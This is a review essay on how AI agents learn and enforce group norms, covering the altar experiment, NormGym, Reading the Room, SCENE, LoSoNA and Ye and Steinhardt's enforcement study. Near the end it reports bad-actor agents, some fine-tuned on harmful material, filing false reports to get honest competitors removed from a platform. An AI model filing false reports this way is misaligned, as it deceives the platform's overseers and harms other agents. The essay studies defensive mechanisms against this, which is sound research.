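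The reward curves include berries eaten and the 10 points that each target loses, but leave out everything punishers gain or lose. Leaving out the punisher's 20-point bonus is reasonable, since real groups seldom have an outside benefactor who pays people to punish. But the curves also leave out the 10 points that the punisher loses, so a correct zap lowers the charted total by 10 instead of 20. The altar agents made more correct zaps late in training, so including this loss would probably shrink their lead at that stage.

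That bonus also removes the hardest problem in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, which is explaining why a buyer would give up a purchase to join a boycott. In this game, as in Köster and colleagues', the experimenters reward enforcement. The free-sanctioning condition doesn't help separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the bonus, because it lacks both. Its agents may have failed to coordinate simply because they had nothing to gain from punishing anyone in particular.

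### Experiments that would isolate the altar

The easiest control would be a blank altar, with the same nine tiles and memory slot but no berry in its picture. If agents with a blank altar did as well as agents with a red one, the landmark or the extra input would explain the result.

A false altar would show green while the rewards still favoured red. Agents start training without knowing what the picture means, so if it stayed green throughout, they might learn just as quickly as with a red one, which would show that the display's content made no difference. Swapping the picture after training would test more directly whether agents had learned to read it. Agents that use the altar should start punishing whoever doesn't match the new colour, at least until they learn otherwise from their rewards.

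The most informative change would be to draw a new colour for each episode and match the rewards to it. The altar would then show agents something they can't know in advance. Without it, an agent would have to zap its neighbours to find out which colour is right, and each mistake would take 10 points from both of them. The comparison would only be fair if the hidden-rule agents had some form of memory, since otherwise they couldn't use what they had learned from a zap a few steps before. Experimenters could also train agents with red and green altars and then test them with a blue one. If the agents succeeded, they would have learned the general rule "punish whoever doesn't match the altar".

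Trivedi and colleagues propose work on altars whose content changes within or between episodes, and on multiple institutions that conflict or are unreliable. They predict that agents that have learned to use an altar will adapt faster in new environments. Hadfield's *Current Research* describes a project to test this in a grid world where a special location shows which behaviour is "not ok", and this time the behaviour varies. The aim is to train agents that look for such a place in any environment. *Community Perspective*, from Schmidt Sciences, the organisation behind Hadfield's AI2050 project, describes much the same goal.

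*Current Research* reports no results. In a March 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell still listed two of the skills involved among the capabilities that agents will need. These were finding and querying sources of information about norms, and learning what punishment has in common across different groups. The essay cites Köster and colleagues' experiment but not the altar experiment. *NormGym* (2026) varies the rule and holds some variants back for testing, but its newcomers have to infer the rule from how others behave.

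### Learning norms without an altar

Agents can also converge on norms without an institution. Vinitsky and colleagues used the same berry field, but nobody decided in advance which colour was right. A public record listed every chance an agent had to zap another, what that agent saw, and whether it zapped. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent that looks a certain way. The agent then earned a bonus of 0.2 points for a zap that matched its classifier's prediction and lost 0.4 for one that didn't.

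This arrangement amplifies chance patterns in zapping. If agents happen to zap green planters slightly more often at first, their classifiers learn the pattern, and agents start to earn bonuses for zapping green planters, which strengthens it. On average, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field, and groups earned more than groups without classifiers, even after subtracting the penalties. The total number of zaps in this game hardly changed, so the improvement came from a better choice of which agents to zap.

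These results are well below the 95% in the altar experiment, but the tasks are different. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to choose a colour among themselves. In the altar and hidden-rule conditions, the experimenters had already chosen red and set the rewards to favour it, though the agents still had to learn to plant. Each correct zap earned 10 points, fifty times the bonus that Vinitsky and colleagues used.

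Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. If everyone eats the same amount, an all-blue field earns a group a third less than an all-red or all-green one. The agents also had trouble remembering their norms, so Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after a set time. In a different game, about cleaning up pollution, they let the classifiers keep learning, and the group's reward rose early and then fell. They suggest that once agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it any more, so the classifier gets no further examples and forgets that the behaviour was wrong.

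Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, used no punishment. Their agents assume that the others share a set of norms and infer those norms from what the others do. For example, an agent might start by giving a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, to a norm against taking apples from other agents' territory. It then sees others walk past ripe apples there, which it considers three times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. Each sighting triples the odds, so after six sightings the agent is about 97% sure the norm exists.

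In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five of 68 candidate norms. Over 13 runs, it learned most of the five within 300 steps. Methods that learn from punishment by trial and error need millions of steps. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had big advantages. It started with the list of candidates and a working model of the game, it could see everything the others did, and its designers had built in a strong preference for complying.

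The learner also accepted too many norms. By the end it had found 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the false ones were near-duplicates of real ones, with a slightly different threshold for how dirty a river could get. Others came from coincidences. Because the experienced agents kept the river clean, the learner never saw anyone move about while the river was very dirty, and inferred that a norm forbade doing so.

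When all the agents were learners, they still converged on shared norms, though many of these were useless. In another experiment, newcomers gradually replaced the agents that knew the norms from the start. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the groups forgot obligations, such as the cleaners' duty to clean the river, even when agents lived for 600 steps. Fewer agents had these duties, so newcomers had fewer chances to see anyone carry them out.

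So small groups can form norms without an altar, although Vinitsky and colleagues' agents relied on a complete public record of punishments, which is itself a kind of shared infrastructure. In their pollution game, agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did worse than agents with the full record, but better than agents with no classifier. A visible rule might help most with the failures in these experiments. It could keep a group from settling on blue, let a newcomer check which of its suspected norms are real, and preserve a duty nobody has performed lately. An experiment in which the altar's colour never changes and the group never gains or loses a member can't test whether agents would use the altar in any of these ways.

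## Can AI agents work out which norms a group enforces?

The agents in the altar experiment had to learn from their rewards what a picture of a berry meant. A language model already understands "harvest the apples", but it can't learn from the announcement alone whether anyone in the group obeys. *Normative Modules*, by several of the researchers behind the altar experiment, tests whether an agent running on GPT-4 can work that out.

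### Choosing among chiefs

Under the folk theorem in game theory, punishment can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour among people who deal with each other repeatedly, so a group has to settle on one. *Normative Modules* treats a classification institution as the solution. Nobody gains by using a different classification as long as everyone else follows the institution's announcements. This is a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is the textbook example, because neither driver wants to ignore it while the other obeys it.

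In the game, Normative Orchards, villagers can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At the start of each step, one or more chiefs announce which fruit to harvest. The villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The GPT-4 agent arrives with the instruction to "be a good citizen".

Some agents also have a normative module, which uses the language model to judge whether the community would criticise an action the agent is considering, and whether each chief would. The module then gives more weight to chiefs whose views match the community's, using the Weighted Majority algorithm. In the textbook version, every adviser starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of it after each mistake, so a chief who misjudges the community three times has a weight of one eighth.

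In the first experiment, the only chief called for apples, while the villagers harvested something else and criticised anyone who obeyed the chief. With one villager, the agent with the module still picked apples, but with five it almost never did. The agent without the module kept picking apples at a high rate. In the second experiment, several chiefs competed, and the villagers obeyed one who wanted apples. The agent with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often didn't settle on them.

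Each setting had only three trials. The researchers also told the agents that the community does better with a single crop, but didn't build this into the game. A bigger problem is that the villagers always harvested the fruit they approved of, so an agent could have done perfectly by ignoring the chiefs and copying its neighbours. The module clearly helped the agent fit in, but it is harder to tell whether the agent did so by recognising the right chief.

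### A debate with an unwritten entry rule

The experiments in two papers that Hadfield co-wrote in autumn 2026 have no chiefs, so the newcomer has to infer the norm from what the others do and whom they sanction. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 4B, which answers 50 difficult multiple-choice questions and can discuss each one with two agents running on GPT-5 nano. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed their norm, and otherwise reply "No response."

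Ten of the 48 norms involve invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "drendal" instead of "and". The others require things like a lightning-bolt emoji, a farewell, or exactly two uses of the word "true". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the questions go on.

The newcomer answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly when it had only a record of its last ten debates. It did better when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. The memory-only design rarely followed the norms even with a frontier model, Claude Sonnet. But its prompt doesn't mention norms. The prompt includes an instruction to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if other agents won't engage, which gives the newcomer little reason to try "gramblix".

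The researchers then added a module that edits the newcomer's draft before it is sent, and tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble past conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that drew a refusal.
- Theory of Mind keeps an estimate of what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

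Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best and followed the norm 61% of the time on average. The model that ran the module made a large difference. Across the designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma and only 6% with Qwen. Some of the variation looks arbitrary. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed a norm of opening messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the required word was "zorbax".

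Agents followed norms that required a single insertion, such as a symbol, 61% of the time, and norms that required an exact count 17% of the time. An agent may know that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. The experiments don't include a newcomer that knows the norm from the start, so it's unclear whether agents failed to learn a norm or failed to carry it out.

### Fifty hidden norms in a café

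*NormGym* does include that comparison. The newcomer is one of six to ten agents moving around a grid that represents a café. It has to reach a counter, a chair or another spot and then leave. The 50 norms include using only one of the doors, moving only on even-numbered turns, queueing in a zigzag, and sitting in an area that depends on shirt colour. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for reaching the spot and 10 for leaving, and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

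The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and updates a written guess about it as it goes. The researchers then freeze the guess and start new episodes in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
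| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four small open-weight models succeeded at most 4% of the time. No published NormGym results seem to cover the frontier models released since.

The human figure comes from 50 people who each tried two of 25 norms, or about four people per norm. The researchers kept only the best result for each norm, so the figure shows that people can solve these tasks, but not how well a typical person would do.

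The tasks were easy for the best models. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, and most of its failures came from breaking the norm on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol failed mainly because it didn't know the norm. On the queueing norms, for example, its success rose from 21% to 92% when the researchers told it the rule.

The researchers also trained neural networks by trial and error, as in the berry games. After a million steps of practice on each norm, the better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of café episodes. The same designs completed almost every task there when there were no penalties. With penalties, they seem to have learned to avoid punishment by doing nothing. They spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they never tried to move.

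### Learning from other agents' mistakes

The stronger models' guesses in *NormGym* improved during the first 50 steps and then stalled, although the models kept breaking norms and being penalised for it. The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that it had to stay more than six cells away from agents of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being sanctioned, but revised its guess only after it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

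The design of the test may explain part of this gap. The agents' memory held the last ten steps and up to five older ones that involved sanctions, so a model never had access to all 173 moves at once. The prompt text also highlighted the newcomer's own sanctions, whereas sanctions on other agents appeared as marks in an image.

Evidence from group chats is more encouraging. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed models in simulated chats whose members follow a hidden norm and react when the model breaks it. In one chat, members respond to bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour after 84% of these reactions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 80%, while four open-weight models did so after 58% to 72%. Models responded to direct criticism more often than to mockery (80% against 61%).

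Jacniacki and Bilski also found that the more often the two frontier models had seen others follow a norm before first breaking it themselves, the less often they broke it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open-weight models did not show this pattern. This suggests that strong models can learn from seeing others comply, at least where the norms resemble customs they already know. The correlation doesn't prove this, because if a norm is easy for a model to follow, the model will probably break it less often and also break it later, after seeing others comply more times.

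Training has helped only a little so far. The NormGym researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7% when the training combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its accuracy at this judging rose from 53% to 84%, but its guesses in the full game still barely changed after it watched other agents. Larger models might gain more from this training.

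### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer that does learn from others has to work out which of their habits are norms. In a second set of experiments, *Reading the Room* gave the other agents quirks that had no effect on whether they would talk to the newcomer. The modules that followed the real norm most often also copied the most quirks. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the module's description of the rule also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two designs that use information about sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied quirks somewhat less.

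Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it uses few words and a missed norm means exclusion. It also prevents the newcomer from discovering its mistake, because a message with both the lightning bolt and the star always gets a reply. The researchers therefore made it harder to copy everything by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded quirks, such as starting with a sonnet. The newcomer and its module knew about the limit, but with Gemma 4 31B running the module, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when doing so means a material loss, according to research cited in the paper.

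*NormGym* seems to contradict this. Its researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which prohibited a particular door. In one, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way.

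Differences between the two experiments help explain their seemingly conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models in the debate experiment, and the researchers chose norms it had already mastered. A red X on a single move also gives much more precise information than a refusal to discuss a whole message.

The scores also measure different things. A NormGym agent can follow any number of imaginary rules and still succeed if it reaches its goals within 100 steps. The models' final guesses contained many such rules. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's much simpler learner, frontier models tend to infer norms that don't exist, but this rarely lowered their NormGym scores.

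### Between guessing and being told

Some models may be able to infer a norm but not look for one unless prompted. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models on 38 group chats in which the members follow a hidden norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word. Each model wrote one reply. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant, without identifying it, the average success rate rose from 33% to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 82%, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed and one model's fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies and may have favored its own, but that can't explain Claude Fable 5's gain.

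In *Reading the Room*, Infer + Edit and Contrastive both include a sentence telling the model that other agents follow a criterion and respond unhelpfully to anyone who doesn't. The memory-only newcomer had no such hint, which may explain part of their advantage over it.

An institution could supply both the hint and the norm. When GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm, its success in the café rose by 47 percentage points, which is roughly the most that a perfectly clear and trusted institution could have added. But neither of Hadfield's 2026 experiments includes an institution. The NormGym researchers put the exact rule in the prompt. An agent consulting a real institution would first have to find it and check that the group obeyed it, as in the village with several chiefs. It might then get a general principle that it had to apply to the specific case.

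### When agents report one another

The newcomers in the debate and the café never get to punish anyone. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied enforcement directly. Their agents compete to market products, attract chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. The prompts state the norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent can report another to the platform. Half of the agents are bad actors. Some are instructed to win at all costs, and others run on a model fine-tuned on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice.

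The simplest mechanism removes every agent that anyone reports. Bad actors exploited it by filing false reports against competitors, and the fine-tuned ones did so without being instructed or trained to abuse the system. In the marketing and chatbot games, the platform removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing game, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others left less for them.

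Having a small language model check each report helped in nearly every setting, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that made a mistake, and in one setting it did worse than chance.

Their most dependable mechanism keeps a reliability score for each agent. With v confirmed reports and f false ones, the score is (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)), where k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts at 2/3. Because each false report counts for more than the one before, an agent can't protect its score by mixing in accurate reports. If k is 3, an agent with three confirmed and three false reports has a score of 0.21, compared with 0.56 if every report counted equally.

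The platform adds up the scores of the agents that report a suspect and checks the suspect once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but it takes four reports from agents that each score 0.21. The platform never removes an agent for filing a false report, so an honest mistake only reduces that agent's influence.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms in 12 combinations of game and type of bad actor. They measured how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing other agents, on a scale where 1 is chance. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its lowest score was 1.77. Removing false reporters outright scored from 0.72 to 6.83. Platform operators who don't know what kind of bad actors they face would probably prefer the escalating version because it is steadier.

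False accusations were not a problem in the berry games because the game engine always had a correct record of who had broken the rule. Ye and Steinhardt's platform has to rely on reports and a checker that can make mistakes. The platform also punishes violators itself, so its agents don't have to give up business to do so, unlike the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model.
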